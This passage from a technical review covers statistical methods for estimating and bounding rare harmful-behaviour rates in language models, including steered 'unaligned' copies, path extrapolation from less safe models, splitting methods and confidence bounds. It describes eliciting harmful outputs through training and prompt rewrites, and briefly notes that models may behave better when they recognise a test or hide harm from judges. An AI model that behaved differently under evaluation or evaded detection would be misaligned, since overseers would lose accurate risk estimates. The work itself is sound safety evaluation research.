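2. Score each response with a surrogate, a smooth measure that training can increase and that tends to rise as the behaviour becomes more likely.
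3. Adjust the copy to raise the surrogate minus λ times its KL divergence from p.
4. Raise λ if the effective sample size is below its target, and lower it if the effective sample size is above.
5. After 300 rounds, freeze the copy, draw fresh responses from it, and compute the plain weighted estimate.

The surrogate can be fairly crude because it doesn't define the behaviour. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate could simply reward delete commands. Many responses would then contain the command without the permissions, and the judge would score those zero. A surrogate that misses some forms of the behaviour is much worse, because the copy may rarely produce those forms and they would have very large weights.

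The penalty measures KL(q‖p) rather than KL(p‖q), the divergence that governs the sample size, because, as explained earlier, a batch tends to underestimate both KL(p‖q) and χ². Responses that the copy gives too often appear in its own batches, so they can affect this penalty. Yang and colleagues also tried calculating a penalty from p's responses, but these almost never showed the behaviour, and the copy concentrated on too few ways of producing it.

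No fixed strength λ worked in every case. When λ was too low, the copy settled on a few versions of the behaviour and the estimates were far too low. When it was too high, the behaviour stayed rare. The method therefore first targets an effective sample size of 0.5% of the whole batch. Once a tenth of the batch shows the behaviour, the target becomes 10%, measured only among those responses.

### Testing against known rates of one in a billion

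Yang and colleagues tested the method on behaviours whose rates they could measure independently. Most consisted of a particular token appearing somewhere in the response. For a target token v, the rate is

μ = E_p[Σ p(v | earlier tokens)], summed over positions until v appears

Every response from p contributes to this average, even if it doesn't contain v, because the model gives v some probability at each step. About a million responses were enough to measure a rate of four in a billion with a standard error of 0.74%. Counting hits in the same sample would have found about 0.004 on average.

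The tests covered 319 behaviours and two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The behaviours included single tokens, groups of three words, and text that a simple classifier rated as profane.

Apart from the problem of rare, very large errors described earlier, the mean squared error hardly penalises estimates that are too low. An estimate of a hundred times the true rate adds 9,801 to the relative squared error, while an estimate of zero adds only 1. For one token with a rate near 10⁻¹⁰, the estimates were mostly much too low, yet by this measure they showed the largest improvement over direct sampling. Yang and colleagues instead use the quantile log error:

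E = 95th percentile of |log₁₀(μ̂/μ)| over repeated estimates

A value of 1 means that 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error.

With 128 responses per estimate after training, the 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 Small averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15, at rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. Most individual estimates were closer than that.

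For the rarest behaviours, single tokens with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token responses, getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten took about 1,100 responses from the trained copy and 92 million from p. Even after accounting for training, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling in this range, at all three response lengths tested (10, 30 and 50 tokens).

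For more common behaviours, training takes more time than it saves. Training took about as long as generating 46,000 direct responses for GPT-2 Small and 54,000 for Gemma-2. The table shows results for three words appearing in a given order in ten-token responses.

| Words, in order | True rate | Reduction in samples | Efficiency gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 2.6 in a thousand | 12 times | 0.017 times |
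| a, the, king | 30 in a million | 388 times | 1.4 times |
| the, was, connect | 1.3 in a million | 2,090 times | 35 times |

The gains were smaller when the three words could come in any order. The copy then had to cover all the orders in roughly the right proportions. The best gain was 11-fold when training was included.

Yang and colleagues also trained only a steering vector with the same objective. On 50-token responses, its advantage shrank faster than that of the weight-trained copy as they required more accuracy. This suggests that one fixed shift in the activations cannot keep the right proportions over a longer response. They did not test Angell and colleagues' method, because that method needs examples of the behaviour to start with.

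These are the best-checked results at very low rates, but they came from nearly ideal conditions. The surrogate for a single token was that token's average log-probability, which closely matches the behaviour. Nobody has an equally good surrogate for "gives dangerous medical advice". Accuracy fell when Yang and colleagues trained a copy to produce one word and also used it for behaviours involving other words. The strictest accuracy target in their averaged results was a factor of about three, much looser than the 30% error in the earlier examples. Fifty tokens is also short for a chat response.

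### Extrapolating along a path between two models

It is possible to use a less safe model without weighting its responses at all. Path extrapolation blends it with the fine-tuned model in stages, measures how often each blend shows the behaviour, and extends the trend to the fine-tuned model. At position s on the path, the next token's probability is proportional to

q^(1−s) · p^s

The path consists of blends of two models, from the less safe model at s = 0 to the fine-tuned model at s = 1. Near s = 0, the behaviour is common enough to count. The method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the behaviour's rate, using only blends with a rate below 50%, and extends the line to s = 1 to estimate the fine-tuned model's rate.

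A simple case suggests why a straight line could work. Suppose that the two models differ only in one early choice, whether to comply with the request. The odds of complying, meaning the probability of complying divided by the probability of refusing, are then

odds(s) = odds(0)^(1−s) · odds(1)^s

The log odds therefore follow an exact straight line, and for small rates the log odds and the log rate are almost the same. If the less safe model complies 90% of the time and the fine-tuned model complies once in a hundred thousand responses, a blend halfway along the path complies about 0.9% of the time, which a thousand responses would be enough to detect. Real models differ in more than one choice, so in general the straight line is an empirical assumption.

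Path extrapolation was tested on Qwen 3 4B, with a less safe variant at the other end of the path. The tests used harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 responses. Path extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it did better than plain importance sampling from the less safe variant.

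The task tests ranking more than accuracy, since an estimator that was ten times too high for every request would still rank the requests perfectly. Small errors in the fit also grow with the distance extrapolated. If the rate falls by six powers of ten along the path and the fit covers the first third, a slope that is 10% wrong changes the estimated rate at the end of the path by a factor of 2.5.

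A more basic objection is that the less safe model may fail in different words from the fine-tuned one. Suppose the less safe model writes complete phishing emails 20% of the time and the fine-tuned model does so once in a million, while both write the disclaimer with a template 20 times in a million. Emails make up nearly all the failures early in the path, and their rate falls steeply, so the fitted line ends near one in a million. The true rate is 21 in a million, nearly all of it from templates. The overall failure rate would begin to level off only about three quarters of the way along the path, where failures are too rare for a small sample to measure.

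Importance sampling from the same model would probably miss the templates too. But it is unbiased, so more samples would eventually correct its estimate. More samples on the early part of the path would only fit the wrong line more precisely.

### Sampling the fine-tuned model more selectively

The remaining methods generate text from p itself and spend more of the effort on responses that seem to be heading towards the behaviour. Many of them use splitting, which replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. If S is a score for how close a response comes to the behaviour, and the thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on rise to the one that defines it, then

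μ = P(S ≥ L₁) · P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) · P(S ≥ L₃ | S ≥ L₂) · …

A rate of one in a million could be split into six stages, each with a rate of one in ten. With 1,000 independent samples at each stage, the typical error would be about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18 million responses to match that. In practice the samples are not independent, because each stage starts from copies of the samples that passed the previous one.

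*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes an adaptive version that picks each threshold from the scores so far, discards the samples below it, copies the rest, and then makes small random changes so that the copies differ. The paper applies this to a model's internal activations, so its results don't transfer directly to whole responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a similar sequence of rising severity levels for models that evaluators can access only through their inputs and outputs. Its samples are prompt-response pairs, so it estimates a rate over a distribution of prompts.

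In *Weighted Ensemble*, Liu and colleagues apply splitting to partly written responses. Suppose 100 responses have each reached ten tokens, with a weight of 0.01 each, and 96 have begun to refuse and 4 to comply. The method puts these in two groups and redraws 50 responses from each. Each refusal now has a weight of 0.0192 and each compliant response a weight of 0.0008, so each group keeps its total weight. All the responses then continue under p, and the process repeats at later checkpoints. The estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that show the behaviour.

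Every token comes from p, so there are no token ratios to multiply and the estimate is unbiased. How the method forms its groups affects only the variance. Liu and colleagues found that the judge's score was a poor basis for grouping early on, when there was little text to judge. Grouping by the model's internal representations at first, and by the score later, worked better.

The main test used TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and a toxic continuation with a rate of about 12 in a million. The best grouping needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. Grouping by the judge's score alone needed more than twice as many as direct sampling, and random grouping more than five times as many.

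The best version returned zero in only 3% of runs, compared with about 84% expected from direct sampling with the same 14,336 responses. But its estimates were still inaccurate, with a standard deviation larger than the rate itself. The reference rate was also uncertain because it came from about a million direct responses, which implies 13 hits and a standard error of 28% of the rate.

Liu and colleagues report better results for Weighted Ensemble than for steering, but their comparison is weak evidence about how well steering can work. Steering can save samples only if it makes the behaviour more common, and on one disinformation request to Llama-3.1-8B, the steered model gave harmful responses 2.3% of the time, slightly less than the 2.6% they measured for the unsteered model.

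Their clearest advantage appears when the definition of the behaviour changes. Broadening the definition of a toxic story after sampling raised the true rate from 44 to 289 in a million. Estimates that reused the steered model's old responses were 58% too low, because steering had concentrated on the original definition, while those that reused responses from the best Weighted Ensemble versions were within about 2%. An evaluator who expects to revise the judge has a good reason to prefer samples from p.

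Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, also keeps a set of partial responses and copies the promising ones, using a learned function that predicts how each will turn out. Learning to predict a rare behaviour requires examples of it, which may be unavailable. Yang and colleagues replaced the learned function with their surrogate and tested this version on ten behaviours with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. On average it was slightly less efficient than direct sampling, because repeated copying left too few distinct openings. Liu and some of the same colleagues have developed an adaptive multilevel version, which they classify as a method that learns where to sample.

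*Trajectory sampling.* Dorman and colleagues start with a complete response, cut it at a random point, and let the model write a new ending. They always keep a new ending that moves the score towards the behaviour, and sometimes keep one that moves it away. Repeating this many times produces responses from a tilted distribution:

p_λ(y) = p(y) · exp(−λS(y)) / Z(λ)

Negative values of λ favour high scores. The method combines samples from several values of λ using the mixture formula given earlier. Because p(y) cancels from the numerator and denominator, each sample's weight depends only on its score and the constants Z(λ), which the method estimates from the samples. This avoids multiplying hundreds of token ratios.

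Dorman and colleagues demonstrated the method on readability and log-probability in a small TinyStories model. Yang and colleagues later tested it on five single-token behaviours with known rates, giving it 1.38 times as much compute as their own method. Its estimates were accurate for a rate of six in ten thousand and about a third too low for 11 in a million. At 1.8 in a million and below, it found no examples, even though the chains could still pass a standard convergence check. Yang and colleagues did not tune it for each behaviour, so a better schedule might reach somewhat lower rates. Changing only the ending of a response also makes it hard for the chains to move between very different kinds of response.

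### Which method fits the available access

An evaluator who can see token probabilities but not the model's internals can use a whole-response mixture or path extrapolation. The methods with the largest savings need the weights. In the table, "lowest rate checked" means the lowest rate at which someone compared the method with an independent measurement.

| Method | Access needed | Lowest rate checked | Gain over direct sampling | Main failure |
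|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response mixture | Samples and token probabilities from both models | Not applicable (the cap is a mathematical result) | Varies; at worst it needs 1/α times as many samples | Routes that q misses appear only as often as p's share of the draws allows |
| Steered copy (Angell and colleagues) | Model internals | About 1 in 10,000 | 10–20 times fewer samples | The copy may misbehave in different ways from p |
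| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Weights, training and a surrogate | About 1 in a billion | Over 800 times in computing cost, for single tokens at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2 Small | The surrogate may neglect some forms of the behaviour |
| Path extrapolation | Next-token probabilities from both models at every step | About 1 in 100,000 | Up to 30 times fewer samples for ranking requests | The trend may bend beyond the fitted part |
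| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to continue partial responses; internals for the best version | About 12 in a million | About 2 times fewer samples at that rate | Early text may not reveal which responses will become harmful |
| Trajectory sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Ability to continue partial responses, and a graded score | About 11 in a million | Hits about 6 times as common at that rate | The chain may never reach the behaviour |

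## What the estimate can and cannot certify

Suppose base-model samples give a weighted estimate of one in ten thousand. An evaluator could report this as a lower bound on how often the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour, as an approximate rate, or as an upper bound. The lower bound needs very few assumptions. The approximate rate is justified only if the sample includes the responses that carry most of the weight, such as the dominant one in the batch of ten hits. A release decision usually depends on the upper bound, which base-model samples alone almost never support for a rare behaviour.

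### At least this often

The plain estimate, μ̂ = (1/N) Σ wᵢaᵢ, can't be negative, and over many runs it averages μ. It therefore can't often be far above μ. If more than 5% of runs gave 20μ or more, those runs alone would push the average above μ. This is Markov's inequality, and its general form is

P(μ̂ ≥ μ/δ) ≤ δ, so μ ≥ δ · μ̂ with confidence 1 − δ

An estimate of 10⁻⁴ supports a rate of at least 5 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a loose bound, but it holds at any sample size and even if the weights have infinite variance.

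The lower bound also holds when the fine-tuned model can produce outputs that the base model never would. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proves that such gaps can only lower the expected estimate. (Off-policy evaluation means judging one decision rule from data collected under another.) If the base model in the phishing example could never write the template, a lower bound from its samples would be lower than necessary but still valid.

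*Studies in Lower Bounding Probabilities of Evidence using the Markov Inequality* (2012) applies the same argument to importance sampling in probabilistic models, and improves it by taking the smallest of several independent estimates. If an evaluator splits the responses into k batches, the chance that all k estimates are at least α times too high is at most α^(−k). For five batches and 95% confidence, α is 1.82. If the batches give estimates of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 in ten thousand, dividing the smallest by 1.82 gives a lower bound of 38 in a million, nearly eight times the bound of 5 in a million from the combined estimate. More batches aren't always better, because the smallest estimate tends to fall, and a single batch without hits makes the bound zero.

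Errors that raise the estimate also raise the lower bound. The scoring bias described earlier, which made 1,000-token weights 148 times too high, would put the bound at seven times the true rate even if the estimate were otherwise perfect. The judge's false alarms also count as hits, so someone should read the hits with the largest weights.

Reporting only the highest of many estimates also invalidates the bound. If an evaluator computes a 95% bound for each of 300 prompts, up to 15 of those bounds may be wrong on average, and those for the prompts with the highest estimates are the most likely to be wrong. A single bound on the average rate across the prompts avoids this problem.

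Markov's inequality doesn't apply directly to the other estimators, because the self-normalised one is biased, Pareto smoothing can raise some weights, and a doubly robust estimate can be negative. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) derives a separate lower bound for the self-normalised estimate that allows for the bias. In the paper's tests on synthetic and real data, this bound was tighter than its main competitors.

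### Sharper lower bounds

Markov's inequality uses only the average of the data. Thomas and colleagues also use the spread, after putting a ceiling c on every term. If Yᵢ is the smaller of wᵢaᵢ and c, with average Ȳ and sample variance V, then with confidence 1 − δ

μ ≥ Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1))

The ceiling can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid. A high ceiling makes the last term large, while a low one removes too much of the rate. The ceiling must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues set aside a twentieth of the sample to choose it.

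The bound was tested on 100,000 recorded runs of the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to climb a hill. The weighted results averaged 0.191. The largest was about 316, although in theory a result could have reached 2.5 billion.

| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the largest observed value | 0.055 |
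| Markov's inequality (0.191 divided by 20) | 0.0096 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality, with no ceiling | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |

The last two inequalities allow for the largest value that could theoretically occur, which makes them useless here.

For a rare behaviour, the ceiling has to be set according to the weights of the hits. Thomas and colleagues never set it below 1, because the quantity they were estimating could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With 28,000 responses, a ceiling of 1 would make the last term about 300 in a million, which is thirty times the rate of a behaviour that occurs in 10 responses per million.

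In the earlier case with that rate and sample size, the average hit had a weight of 0.0005 and the mismatch was 50. If the hits' weights are log-normal, the sharper formula with a ceiling of twenty times their average typically gives a lower bound of about 2 in a million, compared with 0.5 in a million from Markov's inequality. If one hit in 51 has all the weight, the sharper formula typically gives a negative number at any ceiling, so Markov's inequality does better. Even in that case, ten times as many responses would raise the sharper bound to about 6.6 in a million.

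All these bounds assume that the evaluator fixes N in advance. If the evaluator instead keeps drawing responses until the result looks clear, the bounds will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so an evaluator can check after each response and stop at any point.

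The method works like a betting game. To test a candidate rate ν, the evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each response by

1 + λ(wᵢaᵢ − ν)

The evaluator chooses the bet, λ, between 0 and 1/ν before seeing the response. If the true rate is ν or lower, the game is fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore reject ν at the 5% level if the stake reaches 20.

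For example, suppose every hit has a weight of 0.0005 and the evaluator tests a rate of one in a million with λ fixed at 2,000. Each harmless response multiplies the stake by 0.998, and each hit multiplies it by 1.998. Six hits in 300 responses bring the stake to about 35, which rules out any rate of one in a million or less. The estimate is 10 in a million, so Markov's inequality would give a lower bound of only 0.5 in a million. If the weights were very unequal, the stake would grow more slowly, but the guarantee would still hold.

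An evaluator can use the method without knowing the largest possible weight. The reference model can change during the run, as long as each weight uses the probabilities of the model that produced the response. An evaluator could therefore adjust a steered copy halfway through and keep the earlier responses. Waudby-Smith and colleagues also add a predictor, as in doubly robust estimation, but limit its contribution so that no term can fall below a fixed floor. In their simulations, a looser limit gave wider bounds at first and narrower ones later.

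### At most this often

Thomas and colleagues wanted lower bounds because the behaviour they were measuring was desirable. Their second test simulated visitors to a large company's website, and the behaviour was clicking on an advertisement. Two million records were enough to show with 95% confidence that a new system would get more clicks than the old one, which was a reason to adopt it. When the behaviour is harmful, a lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe.

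One way to get an upper bound on the rate of harmful responses is to subtract from one a lower bound on the rate of harmless responses. Waudby-Smith and colleagues get that lower bound by weighting 1 − aᵢ instead of aᵢ, which requires no limit on the weights. But to certify that the fine-tuned model's harmful rate is below one in a hundred thousand, the lower bound must be at least 99.999%. If the weights have a standard deviation of one, this takes about 27 billion base-model responses, whereas sampling the fine-tuned model directly takes 300,000 responses, provided none is harmful. The two methods would need the same number of responses if the standard deviation were about 0.003.

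A usable upper bound therefore needs an assumption about the weights, because a sample of ordinary size shows no trace of responses that the base model almost never gives. Suppose that no harmful response has a weight above B. Then

μ = Σ q(y) · w(y), summed over A, ≤ B · r

and zero hits in N base-model responses give a 95% upper bound of about 3B/N. In the earlier failure that passed the usual diagnostics, the missing responses had an average weight of one million. B would have to be at least that large, so 10,000 clean responses would put the rate below 300, which says nothing about a probability.

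When there are hits, the bound B · r can be far above the true rate. In the case where one hit in 51 carries all the weight, B is 0.0255 and r is 2%, so the bound is 510 in a million when the true rate is 10 in a million. Setting c equal to B in the formula from Thomas and colleagues, and adding the last two terms instead of subtracting them, typically gives a bound of about 26 in a million from 28,000 responses.

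Sampling from a mixture that includes the fine-tuned model limits the weights. If half the draws come from the fine-tuned model p and half from the base model q, no weight can exceed 2, and N draws without a hit give an upper bound of 6/N. Sampling directly from p gives 3/N for the same number of draws. The base model's draws don't tighten the bound in this case, because the roughly N/2 draws from p would give 6/N by themselves.

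Other limits on the weights depend on how the developer trained the model.

| Source of the limit | B | Upper bound from N clean responses | Can an evaluator check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the draws come from p | 2 | 6/N | Yes; it needs only correct scores |
| Fine-tuning made no harmful response more likely | 1 | 3/N | One counterexample refutes it, but base samples can't confirm it |
| Ideal training with rewards from 0 to 1 and a KL penalty of β = 0.1 | about 22,000 | 66,000/N | Only partly; the settings are on record, but real training stops short of the ideal |
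| Largest weight among the base model's hits | varies | not valid | No; the sample may lack the largest weights |

The second assumption would follow from ideal reward training only if the reward always gave harmful responses the lowest possible score. The mountain-car runs show the problem with the last assumption, since the largest of 100,000 values was millions of times smaller than the theoretical maximum.

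Known harmful responses from the fine-tuned model provide a better check. As in the pilot check, if 30 independent examples all have weights below B, less than 10% of the behaviour lies above B, so μ is at most B · r/0.9. If B is 0.01 and r is below 4.3%, the upper limit from the pilot, the behaviour rate is at most about 5 in ten thousand, with a little over 90% confidence. This check is useful when a developer has a log of incidents but no count of the harmless responses. But the incidents must be a fair sample of the model's failures, and users probably report obvious failures more often.

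### How much the prompt matters

All these bounds apply only to the prompts in the test, or to the population from which the evaluator drew them at random. Angell and colleagues show how narrow a result for one prompt can be. They asked Grok-3 for 25 ordinary rewrites of each StrongREJECT request, with no attempt at a jailbreak. It refused for four of the 313 requests, which left 309. They then used their steered reference models to estimate the rate of harmful responses to every version. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimates were:

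| Model | Original request | Most harmful of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.93 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.13 in a million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 in a million | 45% |

The rewrite that produced the figures for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B simply asked how people could spread xenophobic beliefs most potently.

The wording of a request does affect how likely a harmful response is, but the exact ratios are uncertain. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to include some upward error, and nobody could check the lowest figures by direct sampling. To check the rewrites, Angell and colleagues took 100 requests and drew 100 direct responses to the original and to the rewrite with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

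A few very dangerous prompts can also dominate the average rate, so the number of different prompts limits what a test can show. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from real use, somehow learns the exact rate for each, and finds that every rate is zero. By the 3/N rule, the model could still respond harmfully every time to up to 0.3% of prompts in real use, which would make the average rate three in a thousand. More responses to the same prompts wouldn't lower this bound. Without some assumption about how rates vary between prompts, an upper bound of one in a hundred thousand requires about 300,000 different prompts.

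### Forecasting risk on unseen prompts

Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst prompt that a model will meet. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts whose rate is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

A test set of 30% of the 7,725 rewrites gave good forecasts for the other 70% at several thresholds.

The test was fairly easy because the rewrites were split at random. The chance that all 25 versions of a request landed among the "unseen" prompts is about one in 7,500, so almost certainly every request had at least one version among the seen prompts. The results therefore show that the method can forecast behaviour on new wordings of familiar requests, but not that it works for new kinds of request.

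The method also can't forecast a rate higher than any in the test set. If none of the roughly 2,300 test prompts exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero, however many new prompts there are. But that result is also consistent with 0.13% of prompts exceeding τ, in which case at least one of the 5,400 other prompts would almost certainly exceed it.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate beyond the observed range. They convert each prompt's elicitation probability, P, into a score, −ln(−ln P), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that this relationship is close to linear for many distributions.

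For instance, suppose the top prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the top prompt in a thousand has one in ten thousand. Then −ln P falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, the top prompt in ten thousand will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the top prompt in a hundred thousand about 1.7%. A model that looks safe on a thousand prompts could therefore fail fairly often on one prompt out of a hundred thousand.

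Tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler log-normal method were too low 72% of the time. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

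Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. Computing this takes only one forward pass, but it leaves out every other wording, so it can only understate the chance of a harmful response. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used repeated sampling and counted any response with a key word. Its forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

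Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to estimate each prompt's rate with less compute, and Angell and colleagues' method could be used for this. But combining the two could distort the forecast, which depends on the ten highest rates, because the ten highest estimates will tend to be those with the largest upward errors. An evaluator should therefore re-estimate the rates for these ten prompts from fresh responses before fitting the line.

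The forecasts also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is doubtful when attackers adapt their prompts to the model. The forecasts were tested only up to a thousand times the size of the test set, far short of billions of messages a day.

Wu and Hilton define the prompt distribution with a formula instead of a finite list of prompts. Their importance weights compare two distributions of prompts, not two models. They found the true rates, between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand, by running about 4.3 billion prompts, and then allowed each method about 65,000 model calls. Importance sampling did best on average, but it works only if it finds prompts that trigger the behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that, for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no such prompts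 and returned zero.

Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly search for an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because the outputs behave as if they were random. They also tested estimates that extrapolate from the model's internal activations and need no example of the behaviour, but these were less accurate. All of their prompts consisted of independently drawn tokens, so the rates don't describe real conversations.

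*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* shows how much a rate can depend on the choice of prompt distribution. Its method, RareTrap, generates random 40-token prompts from a model's token embeddings. Nemotron Nano 9B wrote responses of 20,000 tokens or more to 54.5% of the prompts generated from its own embeddings, and to 0.93% of those generated from a small Qwen model's embeddings. These rates refer to different sets of prompts, so neither is a better estimate of a single true failure rate. The paper describes its results as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is in use. It claims accuracy only within the range it checked by direct sampling.

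The paper contrasts this approach with OpenAI's deployment simulation, which uses conversations like those in real use but becomes less precise when a behaviour is very rare. Reweighting could help with prompts from such conversations because it makes better use of each response, but the number of prompts would still limit the estimate.

### What weighting can't repair

A harmful response that the judge misses scores zero, so it adds nothing to the estimate, whatever its weight. An upper bound therefore covers only the harm that the judge detects. A lower bound remains valid if the responses the judge flags are actually harmful. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that escapes detection, in which case the misses would not be random.

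Weighting the prompts can correct for a known difference between the test set and real use. If coding questions are 10% of the test set and 40% of real traffic, each one can count four times. But weighting can't correct for kinds of prompts that the test set doesn't contain.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. The importance weight uses p's probability of a response given the test prompt, so the estimate would be accurate for tests but too low for real use. Sampling the harmful text from the base model doesn't avoid this, because the weight still uses p's probability of that text given the test prompt. Wu and Hilton suggest a prompt distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model could receive in use. An evaluator would then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action under that distribution, defining "catastrophic" so strictly that the model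 could not meet the definition by accident. However, their experiments covered only single tokens from models with up to four layers.

Estimating the rate of a behaviour in conversations with several turns requires a model of the user, because what a user writes next depends on the previous answer. Angell and colleagues' formula for conversations gives the rate for simulated users. If real users persist after a refusal and simulated ones give up, that rate will be too low. The weights also become more unequal as the conversation continues. If 1 + χ² is 2 for each turn and the turns are independent, 1 + χ² for the whole conversation is about 1,000 after ten turns.

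### A model reporting statement

A report of a behaviour rate should show which claims rest on the weighted sample and which rest on direct sampling. The figures in the following statement are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and judge | The response contains usable instructions for fraud, according to a language-model judge. The judge caught 46 of 50 known examples, and the rates do not correct for misses. Two reviewers confirmed the 200 hits with the largest weights. |
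| Models and settings | The fine-tuned model is the release version with its normal system prompt. The reference model is its base model. Both ran at temperature 1.0 without truncation, with a limit of 1,000 tokens. |
| Prompts | 280,000 single-turn prompts, which we drew at random from one month of use, with one base-model response to each |
| Rate | About 10 in a million, with a standard error of 1 (plain weighted estimate) |
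| At least | 6 in a million with 95% confidence, using a ceiling of 0.05 that we chose on a separate 5% of the data |
| Direct-sampling check | 2 hits in 300,000 fresh responses from the fine-tuned model, on prompts from the same source; the weighted estimate predicts 3 |
| At most | 21 in a million with 95% confidence, from the direct sample alone |
| Diagnostics | 5,600 hits, with an effective sample size of 110 among them, a Pareto k of 0.6, and 4% of the total weight on the largest hit |
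| Assumptions | All the weighted figures need correct scores, which we tested by scoring each model's responses against itself. The central estimate also needs the base model to cover the main routes to the behaviour. |
| Not covered | Longer conversations, new kinds of attack, harm that the judge misses, and any change in behaviour when the model recognises a test |

The weighted and direct samples in this example are about the same size, but the weighted sample measures the rate to within about 10%, while the two hits in the direct sample are consistent with any rate from 0.8 to 24 in a million. However, only the direct sample gives an upper bound. Without it, the "at most" entry would have to be "no upper bound", however good the diagnostics looked.
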